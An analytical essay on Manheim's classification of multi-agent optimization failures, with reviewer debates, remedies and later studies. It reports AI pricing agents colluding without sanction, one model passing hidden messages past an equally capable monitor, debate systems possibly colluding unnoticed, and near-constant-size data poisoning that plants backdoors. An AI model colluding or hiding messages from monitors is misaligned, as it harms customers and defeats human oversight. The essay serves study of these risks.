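*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) describes a simulated market in which spoofing, or placing fake orders, was profitable. Of the other agents, 500 placed random bids and offers around a private valuation, and 500 compared the market price with their own valuation. Another ten tried to predict short-term price moves from the order book, the list of outstanding orders. Spoofing harmed these ten, and larger fake orders did more harm, up to a limit.

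Those ten agents were exposed because they used more information. A fake order cannot directly mislead a trader that never looks at the order book. The simulation fits better with Manheim's claim that many of the failures he describes are worse for more sophisticated agents. It fits poorly with his remark that agents with better opponent models will manipulate simple agents.

Language models face a similar problem when they depend on other agents for information. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, a listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. Its only information came from four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but it could have worked this out because the lies would eventually contradict honest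 reports.

Accuracy fell as the scout lied more often. Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models fell to as low as 0.62. Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. One averaged every report, and the other ignored a scout once its reports had contradicted those of two other scouts. Newer models made up more of the difference between the two policies.

The kind of opponent Manheim describes would be harder to catch than this scout. It could tell the truth until a lie would help it most, and it need not be outnumbered three to one. One of Manheim's examples is a Sybil attack, in which an opponent poses as many separate sources. With two fake scouts, it could turn the second policy against an honest scout.

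Making agents more suspicious in general would cause other errors. An agent that had learned to dismiss whichever source disagreed with the rest would do well against the lying scout but badly in another test Anthropic ran. In that test, the facts known to all four agents in a group supported the wrong choice, while facts held by individual agents supported the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of episodes. Groups based on other models did so in only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

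### Models 5.1 to 5.3: changing the system itself

Goal co-option requires the opponent to control a system that the victim runs on or relies on. In Model 5.1, for example, an attacker rewrites a spam filter's reward so that the filter learns to let certain advertisements through. In Model 5.2, the filter classifies each message correctly, but the attacker changes its output. In Model 5.3, the attacker alters the stored labels or other data that the filter uses. Manheim cites Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, who found that changing a limited number of training labels could severely degrade support vector machines, a kind of classifier.

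Model 5.2 does not fit Manheim's definition of a multi-agent optimization failure, under which the agent must damage its own outcome. The filter's metric, data and reasoning may all be perfect, and the harm comes entirely from somebody who overrules it, which is closer to sabotage than to overoptimization. The model also fits poorly with his claim that all five kinds of failure come from models that leave out other agents' behaviour, because a filter whose model fully accounted for the tampering might still be unable to stop it.

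An attacker with enough access to manipulate the victim's system directly may prefer only to observe it, which Manheim notes is harder to detect and can help with different attacks. For example, an opponent that has read the victim's scoring rule can look for options that the rule overrates, as in Model 3.1.

### Reviewer 2's question about overlap

One of the journal's anonymous referees, Reviewer 2, doubted that these models were all different. The reviewer asked how Model 4.2 differs from Model 4.1, since hiding evidence and adding false evidence both change the distribution of the data. Model 5.3 also seemed to the reviewer to repeat Model 4.1, since both involve manipulating the input data, and the market-spoofing example looked more like Model 3.1.

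In *Review Reports*, Manheim gave a mostly practical answer. Sometimes an opponent can hide true data but lacks the ability or resources to fabricate data, and sometimes the reverse is true. Tampering with data when the victim trains on them may take fewer resources and be less noticeable than planting false data in the world beforehand.

Manheim conceded that the difference between spoofing and Model 3.1 was "admittedly small", but he argued that spoofing gives the victim false evidence, while in Model 3.1 the victim misreads true evidence. Suppose that shares trade at $5, and a trader posts an order to buy a million of them at $10 and immediately cancels it. Another agent buys shares to fill the cancelled order, perhaps from the same trader. That agent understood the order correctly and would not have lost money if the order had been real. If a genuine trade had misled it, its interpretation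 would have been at fault. Reviewer 2 had no further objections.

False evidence differs from misread evidence, but the effort involved and the ease of detection are poor grounds for separating the classes because both vary between victims. In the review example, ten fake reviews and five missing ones produce the same average. A website could catch the fakes by checking whether reviewers bought the product, but without such checks it might catch neither.

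Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, hardly changes as language models grow from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The training data grew about 43-fold over that range, so the share of it that an attacker must control falls by roughly the same factor. Planting false data in the world may therefore be easier than it seemed when Manheim replied, which would reduce the advantage of tampering at the point of training.

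Grouping the attacks by the access they require would be clearer. In Models 3.1 and 3.2, the opponent must know the victim's metric and influence their shared environment. In Models 4.1 to 4.3, it must influence the victim's sources of information, and in Models 5.1 to 5.3, it must get into the system itself. This grouping would also be more useful to a designer, because an opponent can still post fake reviews when the computer is secure, and checking sources won't stop one who can rewrite the reward.

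Manheim's classes follow this division only roughly. His definition of input spoofing includes false evidence that an opponent puts into the victim's "training data stream", where Model 5.3 can also operate. His forum draft, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, put the example behind Model 3.2 under goal co-option, and he later moved it. The overlap between Models 4.1 and 4.2 matters less, because both belong to the same class. But anyone counting how often each kind of failure occurs would need a rule for mixed cases such as Enron's congestion payments.

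## Proposed remedies, reviews and later work on groups of AI agents

The remedies in the 2019 version are mostly ones that researchers developed for a single AI system. Manheim considers whether each still works when other agents are present, and he is mostly pessimistic.

### Restraining the agent

One family of remedies limits how hard an agent optimizes. A *satisficer* stops searching once it finds an option that is good enough. A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, rates the available actions and picks at random from, say, the best tenth, so it seldom picks the one action that scores highest only because the metric is wrong about it. Manheim thinks such limits can keep an agent from exploiting others and from overoptimizing by accident, but he does not think they protect the agent from an opponent or a system from failures that arise when agents interact.

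His toy models support this. In one version of Model 3.1, an opponent adds 20 worthless options with noisy scores to one option that is certain to be worth 5. An agent that picks the highest score gets the good option about 3% of the time. A quantilizer that picks at random between the two highest scores gets it about 8% of the time, which is still a poor defence. Random choice helps when bad options with high scores are rare, but here the opponent has made them common. Taylor proved that a quantilizer choosing from the best tenth does, on average, at most ten times the harm of an agent choosing at random from the whole set, but this limit offers little protection if an opponent has filled the set with bad options.

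Limits on individual agents don't prevent group failures. In Model 1.2, one extra agent can push the total past the threshold however modest each agent is, so nobody can set the right limit by studying a single agent.

A more drastic remedy is to isolate an agent in a sealed "box", where it cannot interact with others and so cannot suffer or cause a multi-agent failure. Manheim accepts that this works as long as the agent stays contained, but says it is unclear whether anyone can build a box that will contain it. Isolation also does not help with the systems he is most worried about, such as trading programs, because they must interact with others to do their job.

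Formal safety guarantees restrict an agent to actions within limits that its designers can prove safe. Manheim's example is a model of safe driving by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which works because the physics of keeping cars apart is almost perfectly understood. He thinks extending this approach to less well understood domains is possible but difficult. In his replies to the journal's reviewers, Manheim adds that other agents could manipulate cars that follow this model so that they never reach their destinations. For instance, if a car must always brake when somebody cuts in front of it, drivers who know this can keep cutting in and stop it from making progress without ever causing a collision.

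### Oversight, better goals and coordination

Manheim writes that human oversight is already infeasible in many systems because they act too fast. He also discusses a proposal to recognize what an agent is doing instead of inferring its goals. He expects neither approach to prevent exploitation better than people do themselves. That is a low standard, since Enron's traders exploited a market that people designed and supervised.

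Manheim considers better-specified goals the main long-term approach to safety, but he worries that human values are so complex that some exploitable gap will always remain. The toy models also suggest, though he does not spell this out, that a well-specified goal is not enough when an agent's information is false or incomplete. In Model 4.1, false data can mislead a victim whose goal is specified perfectly, and in Model 1.2, an agent that pursued the shared goal directly would still be unable to see the others' variables.

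Manheim also mentions Paul Christiano's amplification proposal, in which many copies of a model work together on problems too hard for one. He thinks the risk is smaller there because the copies only make predictions. He expects the method would be more worrying if developers extended it to copies that act, and that solving its problems might mean solving several of those his paper describes.

For contests over resources, Manheim draws on economics, citing Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) for the point that people can limit overuse only if they anticipate or notice the conflict and can devise a reliable mechanism. He adds that agents may exploit the mechanism. He goes too far when he cites Allan Gibbard's 1973 theorem on voting to claim that coordination "can in general be considered impossible". Gibbard proved that in any voting scheme with at least three possible outcomes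 and no dictator, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting a preference. Agents who all want the same outcome have no reason to misreport, so the theorem does not apply to Model 2.2, where every agent has the same reward.

Manheim concludes that a combination of approaches could mitigate many of the failures but not eliminate them. He expects developers to favour performance over safety, and he sees little chance of stopping the failures once unsafe systems are in use, short of recalling those systems. He also suggests redesigning financial markets and building agents that fail gracefully. Redesigning markets seems the most promising because it does not depend on how agents are built. For example, a rule that orders must stand for a minimum time would make spoofing riskier whatever program the spoofer used.

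### The forecast that failures will worsen

Manheim writes that the failures seen by 2019 were "minimally disruptive", which he attributes to the fairly rudimentary agents then in use. Many of the failures are more serious for sophisticated agents, so he expects the problems to "inevitably worsen" as systems become more complex and more numerous. He also expects them to become intractable if designers put off dealing with them.

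This makes two claims, one about how many interactions there will be and one about how often each goes wrong. The first is hard to dispute, but the second has not held in every case. In Anthropic's experiments, newer Claude models were generally better at spotting a lying source and avoiding conflicts over shared code, and were more likely to end a turf war in a truce. Accidental steering and coordination failure may become rarer per interaction as agents get better at working out what others are doing.

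Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, make a forecast that fits this evidence better. They expect failures among agents with the same objective to diminish as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. But they think greater capability may make things worse where the agents' objectives conflict with the outcome people want. One of their examples is an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which a language model tried to pass hidden messages to another while an equally capable model watched. GPT-2 never succeeded, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time and GPT-4 26%. This increase is in the direction Manheim predicted, though three old models are weak evidence of a trend.

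### What the reviewers asked for

Over three rounds, the journal's three anonymous reviewers wrote mostly about presentation and did not discuss whether this forecast was right. Reviewer 1 found no clear motivation in the first draft and noted that it had no conclusion. After the first revision, the same reviewer complained that the headings had changed but most of the text had not, then accepted the next version in one sentence. Reviewer 2 described the paper as well-structured theoretical work and raised minor concerns, including whether the failure classes overlap.

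Reviewer 3 asked for a discussion of "the scalability of the method". Manheim replied that he was unsure what this meant, since the paper proposes no method, but he added a remark that safe approaches may scale less well than unsafe ones. He also added a proposed remedy, recognizing actions instead of goals, after Reviewer 3 recommended two articles on activity recognition, a field he said he had not known about. One of the articles is about recognizing activities from sensor data, which is a different problem from working out what a trading program is doing.

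No reviewer asked how common the failures were or how much harm they did, and nobody caught the slip in the poker formula.

In a later forum comment, Manheim wrote that peer reviewers had "strongly suggested" adding more concrete examples of failures. He regretted this because he thinks current examples do not represent the full risk. The published reviews contain only a mild request, from Reviewer 3, for intuitive examples to explain the notation. Manheim's acknowledgements thank reviewers of both a "first and second submission", so the stronger suggestion may have come earlier. The suggestion was reasonable, because without concrete cases readers would have had little way to check his claim that the failures are already occurring.

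In the same comment, Manheim linked the paper to *mesa-optimization*, in which training produces a model that itself optimizes for something, possibly not what the training rewarded. He was responding to an argument that a system is more likely to become such an optimizer if it has to model humans, who are optimizers too. He pointed out that other AI systems also optimize, so any successful learning system among them must implicitly model optimizers. The paper had treated opponent models as dangerous because they are only approximate. He now thought the need for them was also dangerous, because it might push training towards producing mesa-optimizers.

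If that is right, improving an agent's opponent model would reduce the first danger but might increase the second, which makes it a less attractive remedy. But it is only a conjecture that predicting optimizers leads an agent to become one, and the pressure to do so probably varies by setting. Pluribus, for example, beat professional poker players with very little modelling of its opponents.

### Old problems under new names?

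Discussion on the Alignment Forum turned to whether the failures were new. Rohin Shah, the AI safety researcher who had objected that fishers would overfish even with perfect knowledge, welcomed the work but asked how it related to existing scholarship. Accidental steering was new to him, though he suspected that somebody had studied it. He thought coordination failures looked like a large-scale prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. He saw adversarial misalignment as a case of the *principal-agent problem*, in which somebody relies on an agent who has different interests and whom they cannot fully monitor. The last two classes seemed to him special cases of adversarial misalignment, with links to work on machine learning security.

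Shah's comparisons are useful, but some are loose. In Model 2.2 all the agents have the same reward, so none has the incentive to defect that defines the prisoner's dilemma. They waste money because they do not know that their rewards are the same. The principal-agent problem fits Enron fairly well, since the market's operators relied on power companies whose interests differed from theirs. It fits Model 3.1 badly because the victim has not hired the opponent and may not know that it exists, so the standard remedy of writing a better contract is unavailable.

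Manheim agreed that much relevant work existed. He listed research on managing shared resources, negotiation, mediation, team-building and evolution, among other topics, and thought that a separate paper sorting out the connections might save other people time. But he worried about the size of the project and was unsure how much it would help with coordination among AI systems. Shah answered that anyone building on the paper would have to search that literature anyway or end up reinventing it. He suggested citing about 20 review articles, which he thought would take tens of hours.

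They also disagreed about how much game theory could contribute. Manheim objected that it assumes players know one another's goals, and argued that an agent with only a small model of the others may be unable to represent their goals fully. He added that game theorists had told him their solutions were fragile under very minor changes to a problem. Shah replied that the assumptions are reasonable in some simplified settings, and that scholars in law and political science drop them where they are not.

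Shah's view is more convincing, at least for shared resources. Hammond and colleagues describe a test by Piatti and colleagues in which 15 language models had to fish from a common lake, graze common pastures and manage industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models prevented the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Selfish incentives can explain much of that result without assuming that the agents had flawed models of each other.

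### A later list with collusion in it

The forum post attracted little attention, with 8 points and three comments on GreaterWrong (2018), an alternative interface to LessWrong. The paper later became a chapter in *Artificial Superintelligence: Coordination & Strategy*, which Manheim presented at an event held by the Foresight Institute. That is only weak evidence of wider interest, because Roman Yampolskiy, one of the book's two editors, had encouraged Manheim to write the paper.

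In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation published a report by Hammond and 43 co-authors from universities, AI companies and research institutes. They call Manheim's paper "the most similar report to ours" but add that overoptimization does not neatly capture every factor behind multi-agent risk. They also cite it, among other works, for the point that aligning each agent with a different person will not prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge. Manheim goes further in his central claim, arguing that well-aligned agents can fail even when their goals are compatible.

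Hammond and colleagues first ask whether people want the agents to cooperate. If they do, the failure is *miscoordination* when the agents share an objective and *conflict* when their objectives differ. If people want the agents to compete, the failure is *collusion*. Seven risk factors, such as private information and feedback loops, can contribute to any of these failures. The two lists match up roughly as follows.

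| What goes wrong | Manheim | Hammond and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the same goal get in each other's way | Coordination failure | Miscoordination |
| Agents with different goals waste or ruin something they all value | Coordination failure or accidental steering | Conflict |
| Agents jointly push a system past a limit none of them foresaw | Accidental steering | No separate class; sudden shifts are a risk factor |
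| An opponent deceives or hacks a victim | Three separate classes | Conflict, with private information and security as risk factors |
| Agents cooperate when they should compete | No class | Collusion |

Hammond and colleagues also ran an experiment that closely fits Manheim's description of coordination failure. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Both copies had the goal of letting the ambulance through, and each would have done well among drivers following the same rules. Together, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in only two.

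Manheim's approach explains more about how a single agent's metric stops working, a question that Hammond and colleagues mostly set aside. Its main weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that it excludes cases in which agents coordinate to manipulate a system, as Manheim acknowledges. He mentions collusion only in passing, to argue that his failure modes can stop it from benefiting the agents involved.

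### When the agents cooperate too well

In the experiments Anthropic published in August 2026, AI agents colluded easily. Three to eight agents sold goods that they all bought at a wholesale price of 10, each trying to maximize its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, sellers undercut one another until the price is barely above cost. When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When it removed every direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

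Suppose three sellers each have a unit cost of 10, charge 15 and share 100 customers equally. Each earns about 167 a round. A seller that cut its price to 14.99 would take every customer and earn 499 that round, but it would earn nothing afterwards if the others then dropped their price to 10. Keeping the price at 15 is therefore more profitable if the game is likely to last more than about three further rounds. With eight sellers, the threshold is about eight rounds. The sellers don't need to send messages because the listed prices give them all the information they need, and a market cannot hide those prices from sellers without also hiding them from customers.

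Anthropic attributes the collusion partly to the similarity between copies of one model. Similarity alone cannot explain it, because Anthropic's agents also settled on one strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where they all defected at the same moment and ruined their own scores. Similar agents act alike, but whether they cooperate seems to depend on the game.

Manheim's list omits collusion because his formal definition requires an agent to damage its own outcome, and these sellers did well. The harm fell on customers, who are not represented in his equations. The case would fit only if the sellers' owners wanted *lawful* profit and the agents' metric left out the law. It would then be ordinary specification gaming that other agents made possible.

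Pricing programs may already have colluded in ordinary commerce. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, many of which adopted adaptive pricing programs from 2017. After adoption, margins rose by 9% across all markets with more than one station, and by 28% in markets with exactly two. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence of collusion, though it is indirect because it comes from the margins and not from the programs themselves.

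Collusion also complicates the remedies. Agents that waste money bidding against their allies need to communicate more and understand one another better, but both also help sellers fix prices. Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents agree on common rules might have prevented the flood of requests in its job-queue experiment, but sellers could use the same forum to agree on a price floor. Designers have to decide which agents should cooperate and on what, and Manheim's classes are not useful for making that decision.

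Some safety methods depend on agents not cooperating. In one proposal, which Manheim cites as early work related to amplification, two AI systems debate each other so that a human judge can tell which is right. Hammond and colleagues warn that such methods may fail if the systems learn to collude without anyone noticing.

During 2026, agents also coordinated in ways that nobody had sanctioned, and these incidents prompted the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. The foundation argues that tests of a single agent might reveal the same bad behaviour but cannot show how a larger group would develop. It found very little testing of groups in system cards, the documents in which developers report how they evaluated a model. The only multi-agent evaluations it found in these cards were Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests in the card for Anthropic's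 Opus 5.
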